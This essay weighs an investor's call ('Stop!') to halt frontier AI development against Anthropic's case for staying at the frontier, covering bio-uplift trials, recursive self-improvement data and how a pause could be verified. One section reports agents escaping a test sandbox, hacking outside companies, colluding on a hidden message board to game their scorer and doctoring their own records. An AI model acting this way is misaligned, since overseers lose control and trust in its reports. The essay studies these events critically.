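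According to TIME, the reason for the plan is that AI is lowering the barriers to biological engineering. Researchers test this idea by measuring "uplift". The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift as how much more able a person is to cause biological harm with an AI system's help than without it. The comparison is important because a model may contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still add little to what a search engine provides.

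The best direct test so far gives the plan limited support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

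Those percentages, however, represent only four people and five people. The trial would have needed around 640 participants, about four times as many as it had, to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, for instance, 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial rules out a dramatic benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate one remains possible.

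Models have improved considerably since then. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), each company judged that its model could give meaningful help to people with some technical training, but could not match an expert's help in developing a novel catastrophic weapon. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk remaining after its safeguards as "very low but not negligible". SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models, was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would resist attempts to bypass them.

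By October the case for worry was stronger. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite tests in which models outperformed experts at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures. Novices lack this kind of practical advice. But these tests assessed only the models, and Teran considers trials with people in a laboratory much more informative, because a beginner may not be able to carry out a good written answer. The developers' own ratings also call for some caution, because companies that sell models to biologists have a commercial reason to play down the danger and a motive to exaggerate it to gain a reputation for building powerful systems.

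The evidence supports the plan's premise for people who already have some training, but leaves it unproven for complete beginners. This uncertainty affects how urgent the plan is more than whether its defences would be useful, since better detection of pathogens would also help against a natural outbreak. AI also makes at least one existing defence less reliable. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would make screening compulsory. But AI design tools may be able to produce a dangerous sequence that resembles none of the known ones. Teran notes proposals to screen for what a sequence does instead, a harder scientific problem that philanthropic money could help solve sooner.

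## What Ralston has said about the dangers of AI

Ralston has warned since 2025 that AI could end in catastrophe, but his advice on how to respond has changed a great deal. When he launched SAIF, he assumed AI development would speed up and looked for founders who could make it safer. Nineteen months later, he was asking the people who build the most capable models to stop.

### The statements before "Stop!"

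In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston asked whether people could accelerate safely towards a future dominated by AI. Whether to accelerate at all, he wrote, was "no longer the question". He also warned of "devastating, even ultimate harm", and claimed that both the most fervent optimists and the most fearful pessimists accepted this possibility. He overstated the optimists' agreement. Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known investors among them, had written in 2023 that it was a category error to think AI might decide to kill humanity.

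In June 2025 Ralston appeared on the podcast The Sure Shot Entrepreneur. According to the episode notes, *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), he described AI as "a set of entities" that will reshape how people live, and distinguished tools from intelligent agents. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, so any harm comes from the user's malice or clumsiness. An agent is given a goal and chooses how to reach it, possibly in a way its user never considered and would have forbidden. Anyone who accepts this distinction has to worry about the system's behaviour as well as the user's. Ralston was still hopeful, and spent part of the conversation on utopian futures.

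By August 2026 he was openly criticizing the frontier labs. He told TIME that today's systems have minds people only partly understand, that future ones may escape human control, and that nearly all the frontier labs are being "incredibly irresponsible", even if some of them mean well. He compared the way ahead to a tightrope over a precipice. He admitted he had found it easier to spend money on the problem than to become a public figure, and added, "Maybe that's a failing." He published "Stop!" less than three months later.

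Others had called for a halt well before that. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted developers to wait for such scientific agreement. Ralston is not confirmed to have signed that statement or any other about AI.

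### The argument of "Stop!"

In *Stop!*, published on 18 November, Ralston (2026) addresses "everyone building frontier AI". His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, each generation speeding up the next. He argues this could lead to models too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control. Nobody knows how to align models reliably, so nobody could be sure what such a model would do. It would also act much faster than people, never sleep, and run as thousands or millions of copies, so people who lost control of it might never get it back. He concludes that developers must stop until they have clear evidence that such systems are safe, and he thinks they are "nowhere close" to having it.

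Ralston illustrates the danger by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans dominate the planet because they are cleverer than other species, and he doesn't want AI to put humanity in the chimpanzees' place. The comparison shows how a gap in intelligence can become a gap in power, but it is less useful for predicting an AI's motives. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers choose how to train a model and can test it before release. That control is reassuring only to the extent that the training works, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that alignment is unreliable.

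Ralston is less clear about what should stop. At different points he asks researchers to give up recursive self-improvement, to avoid creating general superintelligence, to pause "the most dangerous work", and to walk away from "building advanced AI". These requests differ greatly in scope. A lab could give up recursive self-improvement by keeping people in charge of its research and still train a more capable model every few months. Some leaders of frontier labs already accept a version of the narrowest request, but the broadest would end most of their companies' work.

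He also never mentions SAIF, startups or safety products, although he had spent the previous year and a half promoting them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Ralston points out that several labs have reported models getting around controls meant to isolate them and attacking outside systems. The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher.

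*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation that Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to doctor the records of their own actions, and others ended their runs early to gather information for the group.

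This is strong evidence for Ralston's claim about alignment, because the agents worked for days on a project that nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence that a model would try to seize power, because the agents were trying to get a better score, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI also remained able to act, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

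Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that agents with a narrow motive could still do enormous damage if they were more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that less severe incidents of this kind have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

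### Whether AI is improving itself

AI already helps to build AI. Salvaggio's sceptical article *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a METR report on AI's contribution at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, AI assistance added about 80% to the earlier pace. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

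OpenAI has been more open. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The size of the change is easier to see in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%:

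1 − e^(−0.022) ≈ 2.2%

1 − e^(−0.156) ≈ 14.4%

The faster trend covers less than a year at a single company, and it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without self-improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains benchmark scores similarly. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted the same training method a year later. Self-improvement should speed up progress repeatedly, but each lab has had only one jump so far.

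Even a real feedback loop can fizzle out. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement that is some fraction *r* of its size. An initial gain of 1 then grows to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.2, the total is only 1.25. Progress runs away only when *r* reaches 1. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which in this simple picture means that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2. He argues that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't refute him. It measures how much AI helps now, whereas Naam is asking how much *more* it will help after each improvement.

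Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. OpenAI's figures weaken that point, unless gw's explanation is right. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Not all of Ralston's argument depends on a runaway loop, though. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith says he is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that it matters much in practice, because he thinks AI will probably soon be far better than people at most things either way. If so, developers could still lose control of systems produced by ordinary research. But they would have more time to notice the danger and prepare, so an immediate halt is less urgent if Naam is right.

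### Ralston's replies to objections

Ralston concedes that nobody knows whether advanced models would take control, but says that without reliable alignment it is impossible to know for sure how they will act. Certainty is too high a standard, since no technology meets it, but he could make his case without requiring it. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year leads to 10 million deaths because cures arrive later, about a sixth of annual deaths worldwide. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800.

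This works only if the delay lowers the risk. Amodei opposes a pause, but he thinks slowing down would lower it. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

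To make up for the benefits that people would lose, Ralston suggests developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such systems can be useful without being general, but they probably can't replace everything that more general systems might do. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Ralston's plan would keep some benefits and postpone others, and he doesn't estimate how many.

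He expects some short-term economic pain, but thinks companies have barely begun to use the models that already exist. The software industry offers some support for this view. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet it remains unclear whether their users get better software. If Ralston is right, much of the remaining gain would come from better use of existing models. SAIF's companies would then do reasonably well, because most of them sell protection for models already in use, while investors in the frontier labs would do much worse.

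His answer on China is the least complete, because "Stop!" gives no plan for what to do if China carries on. He calls for a verifiable international agreement and says China has at least as much reason to want a pause. He also says there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". That is a good reason for everyone to stop together. An American lab that stopped alone would remove one source of danger and might slow competitors who learn from its work. But if an uncontrollable system would endanger the whole world, that lab would still be exposed to whatever a Chinese lab built.

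### The case for staying at the frontier

The strongest reply to Ralston comes from Amodei (2026), who shares many of Ralston's fears. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month as "Stop!", calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits are great, and he believes that "it is possible to build AI safely". If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

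He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. A careful company at the frontier can therefore lower the danger from everyone's models by publishing safety methods that others can copy and attracting talented people who care about responsible practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

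Whether this justifies building dangerous technology depends on how much a careful lab changes the risk. Suppose the other developers will continue regardless, and together they create a 10% chance of catastrophe. A careful lab that joins them might spread good practice and cut the chance to 8%, or intensify the race and raise it to 11%. Ralston's warnings are mostly about the risk that exists without the lab, which is alarming but isn't enough to decide whether the lab should join. Amodei believes that Anthropic has lowered the risk, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His evidence is his own account of the company's record.

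He also has a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf doesn't think such a company should decide how fast its own industry moves.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with no such stake in the argument for Anthropic, also chose to work from inside the industry, joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and doesn't think any part of the industry is on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly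 if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away.

The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement than their titles suggest. Amodei wants legal speed limits to keep the process from becoming fully automatic. His colleague Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Both disagree with Ralston over whether to keep building more capable models in the meantime.

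### Whether resignations could slow the field

Ralston tells researchers that each one who walks away "can make a vital difference". A resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 partly tests this claim. Jacob Coxon (named by Torres, 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*) left the company and said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that several pioneers of the field then backed the warning. Torres, who is hostile to the movement behind such warnings, suspects a coordinated publicity effort. The resignation clearly won attention, but there is no sign that it slowed Anthropic's research.

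A lab can usually replace someone who leaves. If the replacement does the job 90% as well, the lab loses only a tenth of that researcher's contribution, and the loss shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. The people most likely to answer Ralston's call are the most worried, so their departure could leave decisions to colleagues who worry less.

But Amodei's account of recruiting gives Ralston some support. If companies change their practices because a few candidates turn them down, they should also notice when valued researchers refuse to do certain work. A large group acting together would have far more power than the same number of people leaving one at a time, and such a group may exist. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that progress could outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company is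 under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, but they didn't threaten to resign.

### How anyone could verify a pause

A pause on very large training runs would be the easiest kind to check, because such runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Methods for locating chips, like the one Lucid uses, could help. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit on computing power would allow increasingly capable models over time.

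OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes it, labs would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay below the limit and still make its models much more capable.

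Checking for recursive self-improvement would require someone inside the lab. Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a more practical target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. An inspector would have to find out whether people still choose the direction of research and understand what they are approving. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same sort of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

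The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why investigators' terms of access matter. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning, but the agreement did not cover the extent of the breach or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. One reader of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and said that investigators should have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

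Someone would also have to decide when the pause could end. Ralston's condition for ending it is clear evidence of safety, but he doesn't say what would count as evidence or who would judge it. Tests of AI models may also be getting less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

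Verification between countries would be even harder. An inspector who could confirm that a Chinese or American lab had stopped would see some of its most valuable secrets. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but falls far short of inspection. Ralston wants an agreement that both countries can verify, but he doesn't say what either would let the other inspect.
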